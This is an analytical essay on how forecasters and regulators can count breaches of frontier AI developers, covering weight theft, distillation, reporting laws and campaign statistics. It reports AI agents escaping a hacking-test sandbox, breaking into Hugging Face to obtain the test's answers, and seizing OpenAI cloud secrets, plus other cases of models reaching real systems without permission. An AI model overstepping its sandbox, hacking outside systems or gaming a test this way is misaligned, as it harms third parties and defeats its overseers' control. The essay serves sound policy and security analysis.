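In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without anyone ordering them to, according to OpenAI (2026). The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, and OpenAI had reduced their usual refusals for it. The test environment had no direct internet connection, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the software through which they could install packages, and worked their way across OpenAI's research environment to a machine that was online. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and broke in to get them.

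In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) quotes at length from Hugging Face's timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to relate to the test. They got much further into the company's own systems. They ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

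Schneier asks why the authorities aren't charging OpenAI under the main US anti-hacking law, and how the attack on Hugging Face differs from the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that escaped and spread across the early internet. Intent might matter a great deal to a court, but it isn't part of the test for a foothold, and Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials just as it would have after a criminal attack. An AI agent's intrusion should therefore count, and it should be attributed to whoever chose the target. Cathedral's agents worked for testers who had picked Anthropic, so they belong with authorised testers, and a criminal's agents belong with criminals. Agents whose operators never meant them to attack anyone need a separate class.

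Several incidents of this kind have already occurred. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems without permission during tests, and a fourth in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet while the UK AI Security Institute was testing it. Fortune (2026) reports that a Meta model exploited a security flaw after an outside testing company accidentally gave it internet access.

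Escapes by AI agents during testing also need their own rate, because their number depends on how many risky tests developers run and how well they contain them. Twice as many tests with the same safeguards should produce about twice as many escapes. A hostile government's interest in a developer has little effect on how often agents escape. Escapes may also not be independent of each other. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round broken tools by unintended methods, which would make similar behaviour more likely in later runs.

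The assignment can also change as facts come in. When Hugging Face first disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it did not know which model had powered the attack. A forecaster updating a tally that week could not have told OpenAI's test from a criminal operation and should have entered "unknown".

### When the developer is also a victim

OpenAI's agents also intruded on OpenAI. They had permission to work inside the test environment but not to break out of it, so they were much like an employee who misuses a login. Axios reports that on July 19, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, agents used another flaw to gain administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

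OpenAI, a frontier developer, had a compromise under the test for research-network access. Staff had looked at an alert about the agents' behaviour on June 27 and decided not to stop the evaluation, but letting a test continue is different from allowing the agents to take over the machines around it. Neither OpenAI's first account nor Axios' summary of the later one mentions any weights leaving the company.

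In the three Claude incidents, by contrast, the organisations the models got into were victims, but Anthropic wasn't. The models reached the internet because of a mistake in an outside evaluator's environment, so they didn't have to break through Anthropic's systems first.

### Whose breach was Modal's?

The agents launched their attack on Hugging Face from a machine at Modal, a cloud platform for software developers. Modal says that nobody compromised its platform. One of its customers had put an application online that let anyone run code without logging in, and the agents' code stayed inside that customer's container.

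If Modal is right, the event counts as a compromise of the customer. A cloud provider should count as the victim only when an intruder reaches the provider's own systems or crosses from one customer's space into another's. Without that rule, every breach caused by a customer's careless setup would add to the provider's total, and the largest providers would look the least secure because they have the most customers.

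The customer may not have suffered a foothold either, because the test requires that the intruder acted without permission, and this application accepted code from strangers. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports both Modal's description of the incident and OpenAI's. OpenAI said the models found credentials exposed in public for an account on an unnamed service, then used that account as a relay. Logging in with someone else's credentials would clearly be a foothold. If OpenAI was describing the Modal customer, the two companies disagree about how the models got in.

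Even in Modal's version of events, the customer had let strangers run code but presumably hadn't agreed to let them use its service to attack another company. That is enough to include the case in a broad count, though it is the weakest entry. OpenAI says its models used four accounts on four services during the incident. Without the owners' names, a forecaster can't tell whether the others belong to the population being counted.

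### Weights that leak from people allowed to have them

The LLaMA leak of 2023 apparently came from someone Meta had given the weights to. Similarly, a compressed copy of a Mistral model appeared online in January 2024, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

The test for weight theft, read literally, covers both leaks, but neither is much evidence of how hard it is to break into Meta or Mistral. It therefore helps to separate cases by who held the copy that was taken or leaked. The loss is a theft if the developer held the copy, or a supplier held it on the developer's behalf, and a leak by a recipient if the developer had given the copy to someone to use for their own purposes.

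An estimate should count only thefts if it is meant to judge a developer's security, but it should also count copies that got out in other ways if the question is whether an adversary could be running the model, because those copies work equally well.

### Unauthorised use is not possession

People who use a model without permission, as the forum group reportedly did with Mythos, depend on the developer's service or a supplier's, so the developer can still cut them off. But someone malicious might need only a few weeks with a model like Mythos to do lasting damage. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Mozilla used a preview of it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Estimates of weight theft should therefore leave out unauthorised use, but estimates of misuse should include it and record how long it lasted and what the users could do.

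### Distillation

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, needs even less access, because an ordinary customer account is enough. Most distillation is legitimate. Toner points out that Google makes its smaller Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones.

Distillation, which means using a stronger model's output to train another model, is disputed when a competitor does it against the provider's terms. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used more than 24,000 accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. CNAS cites an estimate that these exchanges totaled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. A company can use such output as training examples or copy the stronger model's step-by-step reasoning. It can also use the stronger model to clean its data or to grade its own model's attempts at hard problems.

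Toner says that distillation lets a company speed up or skip some phases of training, but the company still has to do the rest, so it cannot steal a model wholesale this way. The American developers treat distillation as a breach of contract, although Toner adds that it might amount to improperly acquiring trade secrets if it let a rival recreate a developer's training data.

A tally that includes distillation also needs a definition of one event. Anthropic's disclosure could add one event, three if each company counts separately, or 24,000 if each account does. Any number above a handful would outnumber the real intrusions on the list.

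CNAS argues that distillation bypasses the security developers have paid for to protect their weights, and that it gives Chinese companies a reliable way to follow closely behind. Toner thinks distillation helps them but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. Either way, it matters for forecasting how long American developers will keep their lead, but it doesn't matter for estimating compromise under any definition that requires an intruder.

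### Why "stolen AI" often means distillation

In April 2026 the White House science office sent federal agencies a memo about campaigns, mostly from China, to copy American models. The memo describes distillation through proxy accounts and very large numbers of queries, although the Axios headline, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, suggests spies inside a laboratory. The same week, a House committee unanimously passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to CNAS, the bill concerns the "unauthorized acquisition of model capabilities" through extraction attacks, which also means distillation.

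This language is understandable. Distillation happens on the developers' own services, where they can detect it and publish figures for officials to cite, whereas no theft of a frontier developer's weights by a state has been publicly confirmed. The economic complaint is also much the same for distillation and stolen weights, since a rival gains abilities that someone else paid to develop. Finally, anyone who wants Congress to act has a reason to say "theft", which is a much stronger term than "breach of the terms of service".

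The vocabulary makes it easy to mistake distillation for weight theft. CNAS defines distillation as a form of "unauthorized access" to AI systems, a phrase that includes getting around a provider's contractual or geographic restrictions. The Axios article also mentions the charges against Ding a few lines after the memo, so a hurried reader could assume they belong to one campaign. The most reliable check is what access the accused needed, since distillation can be done through customer accounts, while weight theft requires obtaining the model files.

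### The same incidents under three rules

The narrow rule counts only cases in which a state stole a frontier developer's weights.

Under the middle rule, the intruder can be anyone, including an insider or an AI agent that nobody directed. An event counts if the intruder gained access to a frontier developer's research network without permission, or took its weights or unpublished methods, directly or through a supplier. The rule covers the cases of Ding and the agents inside OpenAI, as well as a 2023 intrusion in which, Toner says, an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology.

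The broad rule adds unauthorised use, distillation and leaks by recipients. It also adds any foothold at a developer, model host, cloud provider, cloud customer or contractor. All three rules exclude authorised testers.

Some entries depend on difficult judgments. Counting leaks by recipients under the middle rule would raise its total from three to five, and accepting Toner's view of Mercor would add at least one more. The table counts Anthropic's distillation disclosure and the agents' activity inside OpenAI as one incident each. Three of the ten events under the broad rule come from the same group of OpenAI tests. The table covers only the incidents discussed here, and a full count under the broad rule would include others, such as the Fireworks breaches.

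| Incident | What happened | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google, 2022–23 | An insider took chip and supercomputer secrets | No | Yes | Yes |
| LLaMA, 2023 | An authorised recipient leaked weights | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's internal messages, 2023 | An intruder took development secrets | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral model, 2024 | A customer's employee leaked weights | No | No | Yes |
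| Distillation of Claude, disclosed 2026 | Competitors trained on the model's outputs | No | No | Yes |
| Mercor, 2026 | Hackers took a supplier's training data | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Outsiders reportedly used a restricted model through a vendor | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's own systems, 2026 | AI agents broke out of a test environment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Modal customer, 2026 | AI agents used an open application as a base | No | No | Yes |
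| Hugging Face, 2026 | AI agents broke into a model host | No | No | Yes |
| Cathedral at Anthropic, 2026 | Authorised testers reached business systems | No | No | No |
| **Total** | | **0** | **3** | **10** |

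## Deciding what evidence makes an event count

Even after deciding which stages, systems and intruders count, a forecaster may still not know whether a theft took place, because most of the evidence is in the victim's own logs. An estimate therefore needs a rule for what evidence must emerge before an event counts.

### Five events from one theft

One theft of model weights can involve five events. The theft happens when a usable copy leaves the developer's control. The developer detects it when someone there concludes that it happened, and reports it by telling an authority such as a regulator or the police. The public learns of it from an announcement, a news story or the appearance of the weights online. Finally, a government or a court may officially blame someone. Each event has its own date, and any of the last four may never happen.

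Each step usually removes cases. Suppose a developer suffers an average of 0.05 thefts of model weights a year, and that firms eventually detect 60% of all thefts and report 30%, the public hears of 20%, and officials blame someone for 10%. The same belief about attackers then gives a rate per firm-year of 0.05 for all thefts, 0.03 for detected thefts, 0.015 for reported thefts, 0.01 for publicly known thefts and 0.005 for thefts that officials blame on someone. The shares are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but here the highest rate is ten times the lowest.

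The events can also come in a different order, and some may not happen at all. When someone put Meta's LLaMA weights online in 2023, the public could download them whether or not Meta had told any authority. An intelligence agency may spot a theft before the firm does and warn it. Recording five separate dates is safer than assuming that a later event implies all the earlier ones.

### The breach of OpenAI's internal forum

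In early 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took design details from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The New York Times reported on July 4, 2024, that the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its models. The breach therefore counts as a foothold and a loss of secrets, but not as research-network access.

Executives told staff about the intrusion at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and also told the board, but they did not tell the public or the FBI. According to the newspaper's sources, this was because the executives believed that the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

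| Event | Date for the OpenAI forum breach |
|---|---|
| It happened | Early 2023 |
| OpenAI detected it | By April 2023 |
| OpenAI reported it to an authority | No known report |
| The public learned of it | July 2024 |
| Someone officially took the blame | No known case |

A count of public breaches at frontier developers at the end of 2023 would not have included this breach at OpenAI, although the company's staff had known about it for eight months. It would still be missing today from a count based on reports to the authorities.

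A forecaster can count the breach in 2023, when it happened, or in 2024, when the public learned of it. Counting by the date of the break-in shows more accurately how attackers behaved each year, but past totals keep changing as old cases surface. Totals based on the publication date stay fixed but mix recent break-ins with old ones. Switching between the two dates can lead a forecaster to count the same breach twice or omit it.

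Even the date of publication takes some judgement. About a month before the article, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had said on a podcast that the company had a major security incident, but he didn't describe it. The date would be June 2024 if the rule requires only a public mention, or July 4 if it requires enough detail to tell which stage the intruder reached.

### Thefts that nobody has found yet

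Recent years always look safer than they were, because firms have had less time to find the break-ins. The size of the effect depends on how long detection takes. Suppose thefts fall evenly across a year, firms eventually find all of them, and the chance of finding an undiscovered theft is the same every month, with an average delay of m months. A theft with s months of the year still to run has a chance of 1 − exp(−s/m) of coming to light before the year ends. Averaging over all values of s from 0 to 12 gives

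share detected by year's end = 1 − (m/12) × (1 − exp(−12/m))

If thefts take three months to detect on average, developers detect about 75% of a year's thefts by the end of that year. If the average is 14 months, the estimated time that the SolarWinds intruders went unnoticed, they detect only about 33%, and the share takes another year to pass 70%.

A forecaster who trusts the assumed delay can divide the latest year's count by the share of thefts detected so far. If that share is one third, three detected thefts become an estimate of nine. A count of zero, however, stays at zero. The formula also assumes that every theft is eventually detected, and some never will be.

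### What "confirmed" can mean

The *International AI Safety Report* counted no "confirmed, publicly documented" weight thefts. By that standard, a theft counts only if it is public and somebody has confirmed it. The developer is the obvious party to confirm a theft because it holds the logs, but it also has the most to lose by disclosing one. A government can confirm a theft that the developer would prefer to keep quiet, although it may stay silent to protect its sources. If the weights appear online, outside researchers can check them without help from the developer or a government.

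An article based on unnamed sources doesn't confirm anything by itself. In the OpenAI case, though, a company spokeswoman acknowledged the incident in the same article and said that the company had dealt with it and told the board. That should satisfy a rule requiring the developer to confirm that a breach took place, but the details of what the intruder took still depend on the newspaper's sources.

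Officially blaming a culprit requires much more evidence and takes longer. A security company discovered the SolarWinds hack in December 2020, but the US government didn't formally blame Russia's foreign intelligence service until April 2021, even though the hack affected thousands of organisations and had the full attention of several intelligence agencies. A developer that quietly lost one model might wait much longer for an official finding. A count of thefts that governments have blamed on other states is therefore best read as a minimum.

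### California's condition that somebody is hurt

Until now, nearly all public counts have come from news reports and company statements. Regulators are about to add their own counts, and their contents will depend on how each law defines an incident.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of incident. The first is unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury", so stealing a model without causing such harm does not count as this kind of incident.

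The second kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Such a risk can involve more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, including intangible property. The theft of a very valuable model probably doesn't qualify, because the loss has to arise from an incident in which the model itself gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. In an ordinary theft, the model does none of these things. If the thief later had the stolen model carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and the attack cost more than $1 billion, California could count the attack even if nobody was injured.

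The third kind is loss of control of a model, again only if it causes death or injury. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore have to report a model that tricked the monitoring system and copied itself out, but not a foreign spy's theft of the same files.

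The bill's backers accepted the harm condition late, to meet opponents' concerns. The staff analysis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists it among several such changes, and says it narrowed some categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm". The condition reduces the number of reports, since developers don't have to report every suspicious login. But a warning may come too late to be much use, because the state may not hear of a stolen model until after it has injured someone.

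California's SB 53 also limits reporting to frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, so the law would not require a report of its theft even if somebody died as a result. A much larger model could also fall below the threshold if a thief copied it early in training.

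### New York's move towards California

New York's RAISE Act began with a broader definition. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered theft, misappropriation, inadvertent release, unauthorised access or escape of a frontier model's weights, and unauthorised use of the model. An event could count without injuring anyone, but it had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which the bill defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused in certain ways.

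That version would have suited forecasters better because it could have covered the reported use of Claude Mythos Preview by outsiders, and also an accidental leak, which SB 53 covers only if someone is hurt. But under its condition about increased risk, a developer could have argued that the theft of a model with strong safeguards, or of one no better than models anyone can download, didn't raise the risk of a catastrophe.

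Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed those changes on March 27, 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final version counts unauthorised access to the weights, or their modification or exfiltration, only if it results in death or bodily injury, as California's law does. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

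New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours, which starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. A developer that has seen two terabytes of data sent to an unknown address, but can't yet prove what the data contained, might say it hasn't discovered a theft. It would find it harder to deny that it had reason to believe one occurred. The two laws can therefore set different standards of evidence, even though they list nearly the same incidents.

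### The two federal bills

The July text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses most of California's wording but drops the harm condition. Any unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt. The developer has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department once it reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

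The FRONTIER bill's definition covers more than weight theft. It includes an intruder who opened the weight files without copying them, an intruder who altered the weights without taking them, and an employee who opened the files without permission. The bill defines a weight as a single numerical parameter, so a partial copy that won't run could also qualify. Someone estimating weight theft could use a FRONTIER count as an upper limit on detected and reported thefts from the firms the bill covers, but not as the number of thefts.

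The total would also include any loss of control of a frontier model, which the July text counts, again without requiring an injury. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models would be a natural candidate. Five critical safety incidents in a year might therefore all be escapes by AI agents, with no thefts.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a draft from Representative Nathaniel Moran dated June 23, treats attempts most broadly. Besides unauthorised access to weights and theft, it covers attempted theft of weights "that the developer reasonably assesses had a credible prospect of obtaining". The wording omits who had that prospect, presumably the thief. Developers would have seven days to report. The Commerce Department would decide which models and developers the law covers.

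The draft lets the developer judge whether an attempt had a chance of success. After the same failed break-in, a confident security team might decide that the intruder never had a chance and not report it, while a nervous team might report it. A count of credible attempts would therefore partly reflect how confident developers are in their own defences.

Another clause covers near misses. An incident that was reasonably likely to occur, and would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, counts if luck alone prevented it. If a developer left a model's weights on a server open to the internet for a week and nobody happened to find them, the developer would probably have to report it, even though nobody tried to steal them. An incident that the developer's safeguards prevented doesn't fall under this clause, although it may still count as a credible attempt.

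Moran's draft defines weights as parameters or other internal artifacts sufficient to reproduce or substantially reproduce the model, or to enable its operational use. This definition is close to the test of a usable copy, so a forecaster of weight theft could use the draft's theft category almost unchanged.

The draft bill's definition is the most useful one for forecasters, but the public, including most forecasters, might never see the figures. The bill exempts reports from disclosure and has the Secretary of Commerce inform congressional leaders, but it doesn't require a public total. It also bars courts and regulators, with some exceptions, from using the reports against the developer that filed them, which should make developers more willing to report.

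### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A quiet theft of model weights doesn't obviously lead to any of these outcomes.

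The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet this duty. It gives them five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the exfiltration of model weights, including self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out. A developer that follows the Code should therefore report a theft of weights even if nobody has been hurt.

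Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it could argue that a theft without visible harm isn't a serious incident under the Act's definition. A count of European reports might therefore include a theft from one company and omit a similar theft from another.

### One theft and one failed attempt

Two hypothetical cases show how much the definitions differ. In the first, an intruder copies the complete weights of a frontier model to a server abroad. The developer is sure this happened, and the theft raises the risk of a catastrophe, but nobody has used the copy to hurt anyone or damage anything.

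In the second, an intruder gets onto the research network with an engineer's password and tries to retrieve the weight files from the storage system, but fails because the engineer's account lacks permission. Staff close the account an hour later. They conclude that the intruder would probably have reached the weights with another day on the network.

| Definition | Status on December 5, 2026 | Theft with no injuries | Failed attempt |
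|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Replaced | Yes | Probably not |
| New York's RAISE Act, final version | Law, takes effect January 1, 2027 | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Proposal | Yes | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, June 2026 draft | Proposal | Yes | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | In use, voluntary | Yes | Unclear |

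Whether the failed attempt counts depends on small details. If the intruder had opened even one weight file, the FRONTIER Act would probably count the case as unauthorised access. The first version of the RAISE Act also covered a critical failure of technical controls. The last control held, but a regulator might have argued that the stolen password showed such a failure. The intruder took no weights, but breaking into the research network could still be a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU Code.

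None of them fits the breach of OpenAI's forum well. The intruder took valuable secrets but didn't reach the weights, and nobody was hurt. Only the EU Code's broad term "serious cybersecurity breach" might cover it. Readers will therefore learn very little from these official counts about how fast developers lose their methods.

### Which rules apply now

Of the American texts, only SB 53 is in force. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that the House received the July text as H.R. 9925 on July 23 and referred it to two committees the same day. Any bill that the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

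*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also describes a revised version of the FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, who led the July bill with Jay Obernolte. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The table covers the July text, and the revision may define an incident differently, so a forecaster should check its wording before using the table's answers. Two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would also regulate frontier models, but neither is law.

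None of those three proposals would override stronger state laws, so a federal count could run alongside the state ones, and one incident might appear in several totals. The state reports will be anonymised and aggregated, as would the federal one under the July text, so a reader couldn't identify the duplicates or get a reliable count by adding the totals.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes another draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, which would impose a three-year bar on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If it passed, California's count might stop soon after it began.

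### What a zero from California would mean

The Office of Emergency Services must produce annual reports on critical safety incidents from January 1, 2027. The first report may well list no incidents, and someone will probably cite that as evidence that nobody is stealing models.

A year with no reportable thefts in California would be very weak evidence that no models were stolen. If thieves took ten frontier models a year, and one theft in a hundred led to an injury that investigators could trace to the stolen copy, the expected number of reportable thefts would be 0.1 a year. California would then record zero in about 90% of years, since exp(−0.1) is about 0.90, compared with every year if nobody stole any models.

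Even an estimate of one traceable injury per hundred thefts may be too high. A state that steals a model to catch up with American developers has no reason to injure anyone with it. If a criminal used a stolen model to help build a weapon, investigators would have to discover this and then show that the help came from the stolen copy rather than from a model anyone can download.

A theft may also be counted years after it happens. If a thief takes a model in 2026 and someone is hurt in 2028, the theft becomes a critical safety incident only in 2028. The annual report covers incidents that the office has reviewed since its last report, so the case could appear in 2029, when the model might be long out of date.

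Developers may also fail to report cases that do qualify. Late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. A developer that is "large" under the law, with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, might fear losing customers far more than the fine. Reports to the office are exempt from California's public records law, which reduces that fear, but the state can still pass them to the governor, the legislature and the federal government.

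A number above zero would also be hard to interpret. Because the report combines incidents, it need not show how many of them involved weights or how many developers they came from. The office must also leave out anything that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity or trade secrets, and the details of a theft could easily do that.

SB 53 also opens a second channel that might reveal more. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can report to the state's attorney general if they reasonably believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt yet. An engineer who thought the company was hiding the theft of a dangerous model could try reporting it this way. The attorney general will publish a yearly summary of these reports from 2027, but it will also be anonymised.

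### Choosing the event to estimate

Most security decisions depend on whether a theft happens, whether or not anyone detects it. They require an estimate of the rate of all thefts and a separate guess at the share that firms detect. A reader who is more pessimistic about detection can then change only the second number.

A regulator deciding how many investigators to hire needs to know the rate of reported thefts, because unreported thefts create no work for investigators. Forecasts that outsiders will score have to count only compromises that become public, because outsiders can't check the others. A diplomat preparing a response to foreign theft may care mostly about official blame, because a government needs it before it can impose sanctions with much support.

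Forecasters go wrong when they estimate the rate of one event from the record of another. With the invented shares above, a forecaster who used the rate of publicly known thefts (0.01 per firm-year) as the rate of all thefts would underestimate it by a factor of five.

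## Choosing between firm-years and campaigns

After deciding which events to count, a forecaster still needs something to divide the count by. Suppose a foreign intelligence service breaks into four AI developers in one spring. This adds four events to a count by firm but only one to a count by campaign, because one actor ran the whole operation.

Firm-years suit a developer estimating its own risk. It wants to know how likely someone is to break in this year, and it matters little whether the same intruder also breaks into its competitors. A government needs campaigns per year, because it wants to know how often attackers strike the industry at all, and every campaign calls for an investigation and a response. Dividing by attempts would instead show how often attacks succeed. An insurer needs both units. It uses the rate per firm-year to set premiums and the campaign rate to decide how much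 money to hold in reserve, because one campaign can produce many claims in the same month.

### SolarWinds: one campaign and up to 18,000 downloads

SolarWinds makes Orion, software that organisations use to manage their computer networks. Intruders got into the system that assembles Orion and added malicious code to updates that the company released between March and June 2020. MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise* lists the operation as one campaign, first seen in August 2019 and last seen in January 2021.

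The number of victims is much harder to state. In December 2020 SolarWinds wrote to about 33,000 Orion customers. It told the US financial regulator that fewer than 18,000 of them might have installed a tainted version (filing quoted in Paganini, 2020, *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted*). Five months later SolarWinds estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers through the update, and complained that the press had used 18,000 as the number of victims.

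SolarWinds gave three reasons for the gap. Some customers downloaded the update but never installed it. Others installed it on a server with no internet access, so the malicious code couldn't contact the intruders. The company also looked at a sample of DNS data, which records the internet addresses that machines look up, and concluded that only a very small proportion of the remaining customers had exchanged anything with the intruders' server.

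So the share of Orion customers "compromised" is either about 55% (18,000/33,000) or about 0.3% (100/33,000). Both are upper limits, since SolarWinds gave both counts as "up to" or "fewer than". Dividing by all 300,000 of the company's customers, a total given in The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*, would lower the shares to 6% and 0.03%. But most of those customers weren't on the company's list of active Orion users, so the tampered update probably never threatened them.

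The number of footholds lies somewhere between the two counts, and the published figures don't narrow that range much. A download that nobody installed isn't a foothold. An offline server is harder to classify, because the intruders' code ran there but gave them no working access, but it seems better to leave it out.

### Why the government's count looks the same but isn't

On February 17, 2021, Anne Neuberger, a US deputy national security adviser, said that the hackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies (White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor*, 2021). Her count covers a different set of victims from SolarWinds' figure, although the company called the two consistent.

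SolarWinds counted only the customers hacked through its product, while the government counted all victims of the campaign, including those the intruders reached in other ways. *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies, Critical Infrastructure, and Private Sector*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, calls the Orion update "one of the initial access vectors". *SolarWinds Orion Breach Hacking Incident Timeline and Updated Details* reports that by late January 2021 investigators believed about 30% of the known victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds. If that share also held for the 109 victims in Neuberger's count, about 76 of them were hacked through SolarWinds. So although SolarWinds had an obvious interest in a low number, this estimate gives no reason to doubt its figure of under 100.

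The government also counted agencies at a later stage than the download. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, points out that the government's count of nine agencies matches earlier official estimates that "follow-on" activity had occurred at fewer than ten. An agency that installed the update wouldn't be among the nine if the intruders did nothing further there.

| Who counted | Number | What they counted | Share of Orion customers |
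|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | 1 | Campaigns | Not applicable |
| SolarWinds, December 2020 | Fewer than 18,000 | Customers who might have installed the tainted update | Up to 55% |
| Early press reports | More than 250 | Organisations breached | Unclear |
| White House, February 2021 | About 109 | Companies and agencies hacked by any route | Unclear, as some victims had no link to SolarWinds |
| SolarWinds, May 2021 | Fewer than 100 | Customers hacked through the update | Up to 0.3% |

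The press figure, from SecurityWeek's *SolarWinds Shares More Information on Cyberattack Impact, Initial Access Vector*, shows that later counts aren't always higher. Late discoveries add victims, but investigators also find that some suspected victims only had the malicious code.

### Converting campaigns into firm-years

Suppose campaigns arrive at a rate of C per year, and each hits K of the N firms in the population on average. Over T years, there will be about C × T campaigns, which together produce C × T × K compromises. The firms have accumulated N × T firm-years in that time. Dividing the compromises by the firm-years gives

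rate per firm-year = C × K / N

To go the other way, a forecaster can use C = rate × N / K.

If a campaign the size of SolarWinds came once every five years, C would be 0.2. With K at 100 and N at 33,000, an average Orion customer would face a rate of about 0.0006 per firm-year, or roughly a 1 in 1,650 chance each year. The government would face a 1 − exp(−0.2), or 18%, chance of dealing with such a campaign in a given year. The two probabilities differ by a factor of about 300, although both follow from the same assumption about the attacker.

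The populations that matter for frontier AI are much smaller. If there are ten firms and one campaign every two years, and each campaign hits four firms, then C is 0.5 and the rate per firm-year is 0.5 × 4/10, or 0.2. If each firm is equally likely to be among the four, its annual probability of compromise is again 18%.

The chance of at least one compromise anywhere in the industry during the year depends only on whether a campaign arrives. It is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39%.

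A forecaster who knew only the 18% and treated the ten firms as independent would overestimate the industry's risk by more than a factor of two. Each firm has an 82% chance of avoiding compromise, so the forecaster would calculate the chance that all ten avoid it as 0.82 to the power of 10, or about 14%, and the chance of at least one compromise as 86%. This is too high because compromises arrive in groups of four, with quiet years in between, rather than one firm at a time.

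The industry's risk can't be recovered from the firm's risk without knowing K. In every row of this table, an average firm faces the same rate of 0.2 per firm-year:

| Firms hit per campaign | Campaigns per year | Annual probability for one firm | Chance that at least one of ten firms is hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 18% | 86% |
| 2 | 1 | 18% | 63% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 18% | 39% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 18% | 18% |

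Treating firms as independent gives the right answer only if every campaign hits a single firm. If every campaign hits all ten firms, the industry's risk is no higher than one firm's.

Assuming that firms are compromised independently overstates the chance of at least one compromise in a year but understates the chance of many. With ten independent firms, the chance that four or more are compromised in the same year is about 9%. In the example it is 39%, because every campaign hits four firms. An insurer that covered all ten firms and assumed independence would badly underestimate how much cash it needs.

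Some compromises don't belong to any shared campaign. An engineer who copies files to start a company, as Linwei Ding did at Google, hits one employer. The simplest approach is to estimate these separately and add them to the total, so that

chance of at least one compromise in the industry = 1 − exp(−(C + N × own rate))

where "own rate" is the rate per firm-year of events that hit one firm alone. If each of the ten firms faces 0.01 insider thefts a year on top of the shared campaigns, the industry's figure rises from 39% to 1 − exp(−0.6), or 45%. A single firm's figure barely moves, from 18% to 19%.

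### Eight compromises can be only two pieces of evidence

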